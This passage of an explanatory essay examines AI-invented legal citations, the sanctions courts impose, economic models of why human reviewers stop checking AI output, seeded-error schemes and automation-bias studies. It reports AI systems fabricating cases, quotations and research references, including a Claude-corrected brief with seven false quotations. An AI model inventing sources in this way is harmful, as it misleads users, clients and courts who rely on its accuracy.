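The judges also criticised opposing counsel, but did not penalise them. Their failure to catch the errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree", the judges wrote (quoted in EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, 2026). This matters because courts depend on each side wanting to find the other's mistakes, and these lawyers missed two cases that anyone could have looked up. Opposing lawyers may also be taking the same shortcuts. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports a dispute in which the lawyers on both sides had used AI.

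In June the same court fined another immigration lawyer $5,000 (Sawicki, 2026, *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse*). About half the cases in his opening brief either did not exist or were falsely attributed to the Seventh Circuit, and almost none of the quotations came from a real case (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026, *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief With AI Hallucinations*). In May an Indiana judge, citing the court's guidance, imposed a $2,000 penalty instead of the $7,500 a magistrate had recommended (Konnath, 2026, *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance*).

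Judges consider both the number of false citations and how the lawyer responds on learning of them. Vaquill quotes two appeals courts that said they would probably, or might, have been more lenient if the lawyers had been open sooner. One of them, the Ninth Circuit, suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and told the profession to report an error immediately and disclose its source. An Oregon judge held that deleting invented cases while keeping the statements they had been cited to support was a cover-up. Deloitte Australia did something similar when it replaced invented references with a real one and kept the sentences, though no court examined the change.

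### The English rule and the people in charge

In England, Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) ruled for the High Court in *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* that a public reprimand alone will rarely be enough when a lawyer puts invented material before a court. The judgment covered lawyers from two cases. In the first, a barrister, Sarah Forey, was arguing that a London council should house a homeless man while it reviewed its decision on his claim. She wrote that the law "requires" a council to do this, but the statute provides only that it "may". She also cited a supporting case, *El Gendi*, which does not exist. The reference number she gave belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates, so typing it into the free National Archives database would have revealed the error at once.

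The false case therefore supported a false statement of the law that mattered to the client's argument. In an earlier ruling, Mr Justice Ritchie rejected the solicitors' description of the five invented citations as "cosmetic errors", although he could not establish that AI was to blame. He referred the lawyers to their regulators and made them pay costs, according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025).

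In the second case, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI. Sharp compares relying on AI research with relying on a trainee's work or an internet search. The lawyer has to check all three against an authoritative source, such as an official database or the published law reports.

The judgment also sets out penalties ranging from reprimands and costs orders to referral to a regulator and proceedings for contempt of court, which can bring two years in prison. Contempt requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true, so carelessness is not enough. Deliberately citing a fictitious case to distort the outcome is a crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison. *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (New Law Journal, 2025) reports that the High Court did not bring contempt proceedings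 in either case.

For organisations, the most important part of the judgment concerns managers. Sharp noted that lawyers already had plenty of guidance on AI, some of it dating from 2023. She told heads of chambers and managing partners to take "practical and effective measures" to make sure that everyone followed it, and warned that in future cases the court would ask whether they had. A firm that circulated a policy but never checked whether anyone opened the sources would struggle to show that it had taken such measures.

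### Large offices make the same mistakes

More colleagues and more procedures have not reliably stopped these errors. In a bankruptcy case in Alabama, *In re Jackson Hospital*, a lawyer at one of the largest US firms filed papers with invented quotations and misdescribed cases. After the judge pointed this out, she filed a motion to reconsider that contained more invented citations. Her firm paid over $55,000 towards the other side's legal fees, according to National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours*. The article also describes a federal prosecutor with 30 years' experience who resigned in March 2026 after filing an AI-drafted brief without adequate review. Закон і Бізнес reports that in November a lawyer for the Crown Prosecution Service, the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, cited an invented precedent.

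When several people sign a document, readers may wrongly assume that each of them checked it. Straight Arrow News reports that a federal judge in Kansas fined four lawyers a total of $12,000 over faulty briefs. One had used ChatGPT, and the other three had signed without checking, each leaving that to someone else.

Judges make similar mistakes. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary order from a federal court in Mississippi that cited a non-existent decision, misquoted the disputed law and attributed statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used AI, and the judge called the errors "clerical". In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit took the case away from him. An invented case in a judge's order is more dangerous than one in a brief, because the parties have to obey the order until someone overturns it.

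### Do sanctions deter?

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) says it was naive to assume that lawyers would learn quickly from the embarrassment of *Mata v. Avianca*. He had hoped in 2023 that the publicity would "inoculate a lot of lawyers".

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the most widely cited count, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October the total had reached 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill. That is about five new entries a day, though some are older decisions that Charlotin had only just found.

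The total includes more than punished lawyers. People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. Vaquill counts 4 entries involving US lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 460, more than twice the 2025 figure. British counts depend heavily on definitions. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases by late October. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases with AI problems in England and Wales in 2026. In one of them, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep.

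The rise in recorded cases does not prove that sanctions have failed. Measuring deterrence requires knowing what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented material, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are. If lawyers used AI three times as much and were half as likely to file an invented case each time, the number of bad filings would still rise by half. If opponents and judges also became twice as good at spotting invented cases, recorded cases would triple, even though each lawyer had become more careful. Detection probably has improved, since judges now know what to look for and automated tools, including one built by Charlotin, can look up references.

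The figures show that a few notorious punishments have not made the problem rare. The size of the penalties may be one reason. Only 158 of the 587 entries for US lawyers record a payment of more than a dollar, and the median among those is $3,000. If checking 60 citations takes five hours and a lawyer values an hour at $300, skipping the check saves $1,500. A $3,000 fine outweighs that saving only if the lawyer has more than a 50 per cent chance of having to pay it. The largest payment on the list, about $110,000, would outweigh it even at a 2 per cent chance. A lost client or a suspended licence could cost more, but Vaquill found professional sanctions in only 116 of the entries.

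That calculation applies only to lawyers who weigh the risk in advance, and some clearly do not. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk caught invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Anthropic's Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. It contained seven false or misrepresented quotations. A larger fine does little to deter someone who believes his brief is accurate, as this lawyer did, but a filing system that refused the brief until someone had opened each case might have stopped him. Feldman's repeated offences are harder to explain by ignorance, but he is a poor guide to lawyers in general, because those who start checking after one warning do not appear in a second judgment.

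### Medicine and financial auditing

Doctors are also personally answerable for what they do with AI. In 2024, guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, said that a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to give a medical reason for doing so. Merely accepting the recommendation may fall below the required standard of care, even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should record why. This could discourage doctors from disagreeing with the AI system, because doing so creates paperwork.

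Giving a reason is also a weaker safeguard than checking a source. A lawyer can find out in a minute that a cited case does not exist, but a plausible diagnosis may take weeks to disprove, and in the meantime a doctor can usually find a sensible-sounding reason for it. Medicine has no opposing side that reads the notes before treatment begins, and its regulators mostly hear about an error after a complaint or an injury.

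Financial auditors, who examine companies' accounts, work under international standards that make the partner leading each audit responsible for its quality. The standards also warn about automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to miss what it misses, instead of using other available evidence, so in principle auditors should be well prepared for AI. The June 2025 criticism of the Big Four came from the UK's Financial Reporting Council, which reviewed six large firms. None of the six formally measured how AI and other automated tools affected audit quality, though they did track how many teams used the tools, mainly to manage software licences.

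The finding shows only that the firms could not have told whether their audits had got worse. Similarly, managers at technology companies with usage mandates counted use because it was the easiest thing to count. The auditors' regulator has an advantage over the courts because it can inspect a firm's methods before anything goes wrong, while a judge sees only the filed brief.

### Consulting has no licence and no opponent

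Like members of these professions, management consultants sell judgments that clients rely on. But anyone can practise as a consultant, and no regulator can stop a person from doing so after a bad report. Consultants at the Big Four don't need a licence, although the firms' auditors do. A consultant's duties to the client depend mainly on the contract and the general law.

Consulting reports also have no opposing party reading them for errors. The client chose the firm, often wants to publish by a fixed date and may welcome the conclusions. In *Flycatcher*, another party's lawyer found the invented cases two days after the filing. Deloitte Australia's client had the firm's report for seven weeks before a reporter asked questions.

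A second Deloitte report, in Canada, went unchallenged for longer. The province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid the firm nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page health workforce plan, published in May 2025. That November The Independent, a local news outlet, found at least four citations to research that did not exist, some of which named real researchers as authors. Deloitte Canada replied that it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, that it would correct them and that it stood by its recommendations. The Australian firm had defended its report in much the same way. In both cases the firm was vouching for the conclusions of its own work, whereas a judge who finds an invented case can decide independently whether the argument holds without it.

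Courts publish their decisions, and Charlotin collects them, but many consulting reports go only to a private client, and the people who read them may not recognise an invented source. Both Deloitte reports were public documents on contested subjects, which gave outsiders a reason to read the footnotes. The long list of court cases therefore does not show that lawyers check less carefully than consultants. Errors that a firm's own staff catch before delivery do not become public in either field, so the public record does not show how often internal checks succeed.

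## Why a worker may stop checking as AI improves

How often internal checks succeed depends partly on whether the people doing them find checking worthwhile. A check takes time on every document, but it prevents a loss only on documents that contain an error. A worker who weighs only personal costs and benefits will check when

chance of an error × chance of catching it × personal loss if it escapes > cost of checking

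Better AI lowers the first term and need not change the others, so at some error rate checking stops being worth the worker's time.

Suppose that checking a document takes time and effort worth $20 to the worker and catches 80 per cent of errors. An error that gets through costs the worker $1,000, perhaps through a smaller bonus, and costs the firm $50,000. Checking a document that contains an error therefore saves the worker $800 on average, so checking every document is worthwhile for the worker only if more than 2.5 per cent of them contain an error.

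| AI error rate | Does the worker check? | Documents that go out wrong | Firm's average loss per document | Firm's average loss if the worker always checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 2% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 3% | Yes | 0.6% | $300 | $300 |
| 2.4% | No | 2.4% | $1,200 | $240 |
| 1% | No | 1% | $500 | $100 |

A firm that moves from the 10 per cent system to the 2.4 per cent system lets more errors through. If the error rate then falls to 1 per cent, the firm loses half as much as it did at the start, even though nobody checks. But a $20 check would still save it $400 a document. With $50,000 at stake, the firm would want checking to continue until only one document in 2,000 had an error.

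The worker in this example has judged the AI system correctly, so the problem differs from automation bias, though the two can look the same to an observer. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua calls it "falling asleep at the wheel". A Harvard article summarises his hypothesis that the better the AI is, the less incentive people have to make an effort themselves.

### The contracting paradox

A firm can try to restore checking by giving the worker more to gain or lose. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school found that this becomes very expensive as AI improves, a problem they called the human–AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, firms may respond by delaying advanced AI, by relying on AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system to keep people engaged. They may do so even when a person and AI together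 would produce the best result.

The last response makes sense in the example because the firm loses $300 a document with the 3 per cent system, whose output the worker checks, and $500 a document with the 1 per cent system, whose output the worker doesn't check.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, an employer supplies an AI system that gets each task wrong with probability p, and the worker knows p. The worker can submit the AI's answer untouched or put effort into looking for a mistake. More effort catches more mistakes, with diminishing returns. The employer cannot see this effort and bases pay, which cannot be negative, on which submitted answers are correct.

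If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, and the worker is indifferent to risk, average pay has to grow at least as fast as 1/p to keep the worker checking. To see why, suppose the firm replaces the $1,000 loss with a reward for every correct document. A check raises the chance of earning the reward by only p × 0.8, so the reward has to be at least

$20 / (p × 0.8)

The payment is $2,500 at a 1 per cent error rate and $25,000 at 0.1 per cent. Almost every document is correct, so the firm makes the payment on almost every document. At the 1 per cent rate, even a worker who never checked would collect it 99 per cent of the time. The check saves the firm only $400 a document, so the firm does better to let errors through than to pay for checking this way.

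Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe a similar effect in investment. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, which raises the worker's "rent", the part of pay beyond what compensates them for their effort.

Rewarding only a random sample of documents doesn't reduce the firm's average payment. If the firm examined 2 per cent of documents, it would have to pay $125,000 for each correct one in the sample to give the worker the same incentive, and the average across all documents would again be about $2,500.

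Yin and colleagues also consider more complicated rules, such as a bonus that depends on overall accuracy. Their bound is much weaker for these rules. For a worker indifferent to risk, pay has to grow only with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the error rate. When the error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, this logarithm rises by half, while 1/p rises tenfold.

The proof of this second result requires one pay rule to keep the worker checking at every error rate. Firms can change the rule when the AI improves, and may then do far better. Suppose the firm pays $4,500 for each batch of 100 documents without a single error. At a 1 per cent error rate, a worker who checks everything earns the bonus about 82 per cent of the time, and one who checks nothing earns it about 37 per cent of the time. Checking everything raises the expected bonus by slightly more than the $2,000 that 100 checks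 cost, so the worker gains by checking, and the firm spends about $37 a document.

A batch bonus has drawbacks. Careful workers lose it nearly one time in five. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a batch has to contain about 1,000 documents to keep the cost down. The firm also has to find out whether every document was right, and if it could do that cheaply, it would have little need for the worker's check.

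The result also fails if the firm can impose penalties, because it assumes that pay is never negative. At a 1 per cent error rate, the firm could pay $25 a document and deduct $2,500 for each escaped error. A worker who checked would lose an average of $5 a document to deductions and keep $20, exactly the cost of the check. At 0.1 per cent, the deduction would have to be $25,000, but the average cost to the firm would still be $20 a document.

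Few employees could pay $25,000, and a penalty works only up to what a person can lose. A professional licence may be worth much more than that, so the threat of losing it could deter workers even when errors are rare. But the threat has to be credible, and most of the recorded US cases of lawyers citing invented material mention no professional sanction.

Another remedy is to make errors easier to predict. Suppose the 2.4 per cent of documents with errors all fall among the one fifth that contain citations. The error rate in that fifth is 12 per cent, so the worker checks only those documents, and 0.48 per cent of all documents go out with errors. The Wharton summary therefore recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Firms may struggle to find such systems, because current models still sometimes fail on questions that people find easy.

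### Seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose changing the firm's rewards so that the worker earns a bonus for each seeded error corrected. Seeded errors, which they call sentinels, are known mistakes that the firm puts into the work to test or reward the person checking it. The worker knows how often these errors occur but not which documents contain them.

If 2 per cent of documents contain a seeded error and the worker catches 80 per cent of them, a bonus of $1,250 for each one caught makes a check worth $20 on average (0.02 × 0.8 × $1,250). The firm therefore pays an average of $20 a document, compared with about $2,500 under the reward for correct output. This amount does not depend on the AI system's own error rate, so the bonus need not rise as the AI improves. Preparing the seeded errors at $100 each would add $2 a document, still far less than the $400 that checking saves at a 1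 per cent error rate.

The firm also does not have to establish whether ordinary documents are correct, because it pays the worker only for finding mistakes it planted. It does have to remove any planted mistakes the worker misses. In the example, these would affect 0.4 per cent of documents, twice as many as the AI errors that escape a check. If the firm lost track of them, most of the errors that escaped would be ones it had planted.

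Yin and colleagues suggest two ways of making them. The firm can alter AI outputs, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce mistakes unlike the AI's own. Or it can reuse past outputs in which someone found a real AI error. These look natural, but the firm needs to have collected enough of them.

If workers could recognise every seeded error without checking, they would collect the bonuses and let everything else through unread. Partial recognition is less damaging. The bonus needed depends on how likely the worker thinks it is that an ordinary-looking document contains a seeded error. If the worker puts that chance at 1 per cent instead of 2, the bonus has to double to $2,500.

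The researchers tested their scheme in simulations where people label data to help estimate a quantity, such as public approval of political messages. The scheme, combined with a better choice of which items to label, cut the budget needed for an equally precise estimate by roughly 80 per cent on survey data and 70 per cent on protein data. The simulated workers chose their effort using a formula from the model, so these savings are weak evidence of how real employees would behave.

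### Working by hand, checking or passing it on

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. A worker who detects an AI error redoes the task. The worker and the institution both value success, but the institution has more at stake and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

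In the main illustration, the worker succeeds at 75 per cent of tasks and the AI at 65 per cent. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. If a worker cannot spot AI errors at all and doing a task by hand takes 1 unit of effort, handing it to the AI would save that unit. But it would also lower the chance of success by 10 percentage points, a loss of 1.4 units to the worker, so the worker keeps doing the task by hand.

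If the AI's success rate rises to 70 per cent, a worker who hands over a task loses only 0.7 units from the lower chance of success and still saves 1 unit of effort. The worker therefore hands over every task, and the success rate falls from 75 to 70 per cent. The institution, which counts 30 per cent of the effort saved, loses 1 unit per task as a result of the AI's improvement.

The switch is abrupt because each task handed over changes the worker's expected payoff by the same amount. If handing over one task is worthwhile, so is handing over all of them. One worker can therefore hand over every task while another of almost equal ability hands over none.

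Suppose the AI still succeeds 65 per cent of the time, and a worker who finds effort just as burdensome can spot some errors. Below a certain level of checking ability, this worker does every task by hand and succeeds 75 per cent of the time. Just above that level, the worker delegates every task to the AI, checks with about three quarters of the maximum effort and catches about 35 per cent of its errors. The success rate falls to about 74 per cent. A little training in checking can therefore slightly lower the quality of the work, because the worker starts delegating before they can catch enough errors to match their success rate by hand.

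The change between checked and unchecked delegation is more gradual in this model, where checking effort starts from zero and grows with the worker's ability. The $20 example has a sudden stop because it treats a check as something a worker either does or skips. Even the switch away from manual work becomes gradual when Huang and colleagues make each further step towards full delegation more burdensome for the worker.

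The institution gains most from people who are slow at the task but good at checking, some of whom can now meet a standard they used to miss. People who work quickly by hand but check badly may fall below that standard. Overconfidence in the AI makes more people's work worse. A tight time limit can also rule out both manual work and thorough checking, so that the only feasible choice is to delegate to the AI without checking.

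In the model, by contrast, paying for checking effort makes more workers check what they delegate. But the institution can only pay for effort it can observe, and careful checking leaves little trace. If a deliberately planted error is corrected, that at least shows that someone found a problem.

Huang and colleagues also fit their model to one clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 of 38 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI. The AI alone did so in 14. Using AI cut the average time per case by about a third. This resembles the trade-off in the theory, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the researchers present the exercise to illustrate how to use data in the model.

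### Do people respond to rewards for effort?

All these models assume that people put in less effort when the reward is smaller. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) derive a similar condition for someone deciding whether to accept an AI answer or work one out. If working out an answer takes effort worth 1 penny and a correct answer earns 6 pence, a person can rationally accept an AI answer that is up to 17 percentage points less likely to be right than their own.

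They then tested different rewards on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw an AI suggestion and could accept it or choose an answer themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 more if they had chosen it themselves. A third earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 6 more if they had chosen it themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

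The first group accepted the AI suggestion without trying the task themselves for 51 per cent of images, the second for 13 per cent and the third for 20 per cent. These large differences support the premise that people rely on AI partly because effort isn't rewarded.

Accuracy barely differed between the groups, at 64.3 per cent in the first, 63.2 per cent in the second and 65.3 per cent in the third. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant, but they amount to about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is well within chance for groups of 60 if each person counts as one observation. The targeted bonus was associated with a larger gain, of about 7 percentage points, on images where people usually outperform AI, but by the same standard this could still be chance.

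Some of the extra effort was only apparent. People in the second group chose to answer for themselves and then submitted the AI's answer, which they had just seen, at a rate of 45 per cent, compared with 17 per cent in the first group. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, but several participants wrote that they had copied the AI's answer for the bonus. A bonus for catching seeded errors is harder to exploit, because copying the AI's answer earns nothing.

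The experiment rewarded people for solving problems themselves rather than for finding faults in a finished document, and it did not vary the AI's accuracy. It therefore supports the link between rewards and effort, but it did not test whether people check less as AI improves.

### Workers who care about quality

Many people check their work for reasons other than money. Whether those reasons keep them checking as AI improves depends on what they care about. Someone who takes satisfaction in catching errors, or feels bad when one escapes, has more reason to check, but that reason still weakens as errors become rarer. If an escaped error feels as bad as losing another $1,000, the worker in the first example stops checking when the chance of an error falls to 1.25 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent.

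Some workers care about having done the job properly. If signing an unread document feels at least as bad to them as losing $20, they will check it however low the error rate is, because the discomfort doesn't depend on whether the document contains an error. Professional duties can work the same way. A lawyer's duty to read every cited case does not weaken as invented cases become rarer.

The Wharton summary claims that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but gives no evidence. The court cases over invented citations show that a duty to check can fail, but they don't show how often it works.

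### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have long used a form of seeded error to test the security officers who search X-ray images of baggage. Software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of 1 to 4 per cent of bags. When officers report a suspicious item, they learn at once whether the software added it. If it did, they check the X-ray again without the added image. European Union rules require extra training for officers who find too few of the added items, and some airports reward or penalise officers based on their scores.

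Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the officers' scores with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who found more planted images were also more likely to catch the real items. Seeded errors can therefore provide a useful measure of how people perform on the real task.

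Planting images plausibly makes officers more vigilant, since people miss more targets when targets are rare, and planted images make them less rare. But the airport used planted images throughout, so the study has no comparison with officers who saw none. The officers also searched the bags themselves, on machines without automatic explosive detection, whereas an office worker checks an answer supplied by AI.

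Planted images do not always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 of them. They judged that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through another object, or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for bags. The officers knew that every image contained a planted threat and had just learned what flaws to look for, so they probably noticed more than they would have at work.

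Seeded errors can also be too easy to find, which rewards superficial checking. An officer has to look at the image to find the gun on the purse, but a glance is enough. If Deloitte's client had tested its reviewers with broken links and missing page numbers, the reviewers might have scored well and still missed the invented books.

Judging individuals by their scores also requires many seeded errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per officer gave a reasonably consistent measure if the images were hard enough. They recommend greater precision when a score has consequences for the officer. By their formula, meeting the lower of the two stricter standards they mention would take about 170 images per officer.

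An office worker who handles ten documents a day, with seeded errors in 2 per cent of them, encounters one seeded error a week. If office work resembled baggage screening, it would take more than three years for the worker to encounter the 170 the firm would need. From the first week, the firm could pay a bonus for each seeded error caught, but it could not fairly discipline anyone for a low score until much later. A team of 20 would encounter 170 in about two months, though the combined score would not show which members were checking.

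## Human oversight: what a reviewer needs to catch errors

Bonuses and planted mistakes can give people a reason to check an AI system's work, but reviewers also need the source documents, the expertise and the power to stop a faulty system. Without these, they will let errors through however hard they try.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and its output and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law requires it. Because oversight must be deliberate, catching an error by luck does not count. The organisation has to choose the overseers, train them and explicitly give them the job. Under this definition, oversight also depends on results, so signing every document counts only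 if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

Organisations often confuse the activities this definition covers. Someone who approves each output reads every letter, diagnosis or decision before it takes effect. Someone who monitors a running system looks at many outputs together, along with complaints and error rates, and may notice a pattern that no single case reveals, such as a hiring tool rejecting too many older applicants. Someone who can intervene is able to correct an output, suspend the system or send it back for changes.

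An organisation can have any of these without the others. A clerk may have to approve every letter but be unable to suspend the tool that writes them. An engineer may be able to switch a tool off but lack the information to decide when. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects the AI report on one patient's scan, safety officers watch for a decline in the tool's accuracy, and the clinical lead can suspend it. When the researchers applied their framework to hiring, they noticed a risk in dividing the work this way, because two official overseers could each leave the checking to the other.

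### Five conditions for catching an error

Suppose an insurer's AI system drafts a letter refusing a claim for flood damage, because the standard policy excludes floods. This customer had paid for an extra clause that covers them. An employee has to approve the letter before it goes out, and needs five things to stop it:

- **Information.** If the screen shows the letter but not the customer's policy, the employee cannot see the mistake.
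- **Skill.** An employee who sees the extra clause but does not know that it overrides the exclusion will approve the letter.
- **Time.** A quota of 40 letters an hour leaves 90 seconds for each, which is too little to read a 30-page policy.
- **Authority.** The employee may spot the mistake but work with software that lets only a manager reverse a refusal, under a manager who wants the queue cleared.
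- **Motive.** If the insurer pays by the letter, and nobody hears from customers who give up, the employee gains nothing by looking.

In every version, the insurer can truthfully say that a person approved the letter. If each of the five conditions holds for nine letters in ten, independently of the others, all five hold for only 59 per cent of letters. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that organisations can keep oversight in name while losing the ability to examine the AI system's recommendations.

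Skill may be the hardest condition to maintain, because people who rely on AI get less practice without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of 19 experienced endoscopists. After AI became routine in their colonoscopies, they found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 22.4 per cent of unaided examinations, down from 28.4 per cent. But the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly. The study does not establish that AI eroded the endoscopists' skill, but it is a reason to test reviewers' unaided skill now and then.

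Motivation helps, but it cannot replace the other conditions. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked members of the public about small visual details in films, using questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong. In one of five experiments, people without AI answered 28 per cent of the questions correctly and declined to answer 17 per cent. Those with access to the AI got 10 per cent right and declined only 1 per cent. When the researchers paid 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, people with AI access asked for advice slightly less often and got 17 per cent right, which was still worse than unpaid people without AI. Most participants probably could not remember details such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, so even those who wanted to be right had little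 to check the AI's answer against.

### Automation bias in a flight simulator

Psychologists were studying these problems in aviation long before chatbots existed, and they divided the mistakes that result from automation bias into two kinds. A person makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong instruction without checking other evidence, or despite evidence against it.

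In *Automation*, a report on research that NASA funded in the 1990s, Linda Skitka describes an experiment to measure both. Eighty students performed a simplified version of a pilot's monitoring work. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and other instruments were always right.

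The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 among students without it. Six other times, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students thought that the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. They trusted it less than it deserved and still failed to catch its mistakes, so too much trust does not explain these errors. Yet they performed better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the students without an aid, because the aid's many correct prompts helped them more than its few mistakes hurt them. An organisation that looked only at average accuracy would see the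 improvement and miss the new kind of error.

Wrong AI suggestions often mislead experts too, though less often than they mislead novices. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent and 20 per cent correctly.

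### Trials with doctors using recent AI

In the experiment closest to ordinary office work, doctors approved AI-drafted replies to patients' messages without reading each one closely. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how researchers gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages with AI-drafted answers in 2025. Four drafts contained errors, and the doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it. They sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unchanged, according to Epocrates, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not deal with the errors adequately. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error.

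Training may not solve this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an older model, and about 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group given sound advice.

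That gap overstates how far the errors misled people, because the trial had no group without AI. A doctor who ignored a faulty recommendation would still score lower than one who learned from a good recommendation. The gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, and nobody can separate the two using these results.

Giving reviewers a clue about where to look seems to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The result does not show whether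 they examined the red cases more closely or just followed the light, which would matter whenever the light was wrong.

Citations are a riskier guide to whether an AI answer is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

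When the doctor had been right and the AI system was wrong, doctors who thought that none of the sources supported the AI's answer kept their own correct answer 23 times out of 25. Those who thought that a source did support it kept theirs only 8 times out of 23. The samples are small, and the doctors judged the sources themselves, so some may have read support into a source because the AI's answer had already persuaded them. Even so, a reviewer who finds a source that seems to support the AI's answer has not finished checking. Explanations can also fail to prevent errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them visual explanations did not remove the effect.

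### Why the measured harm varies so much

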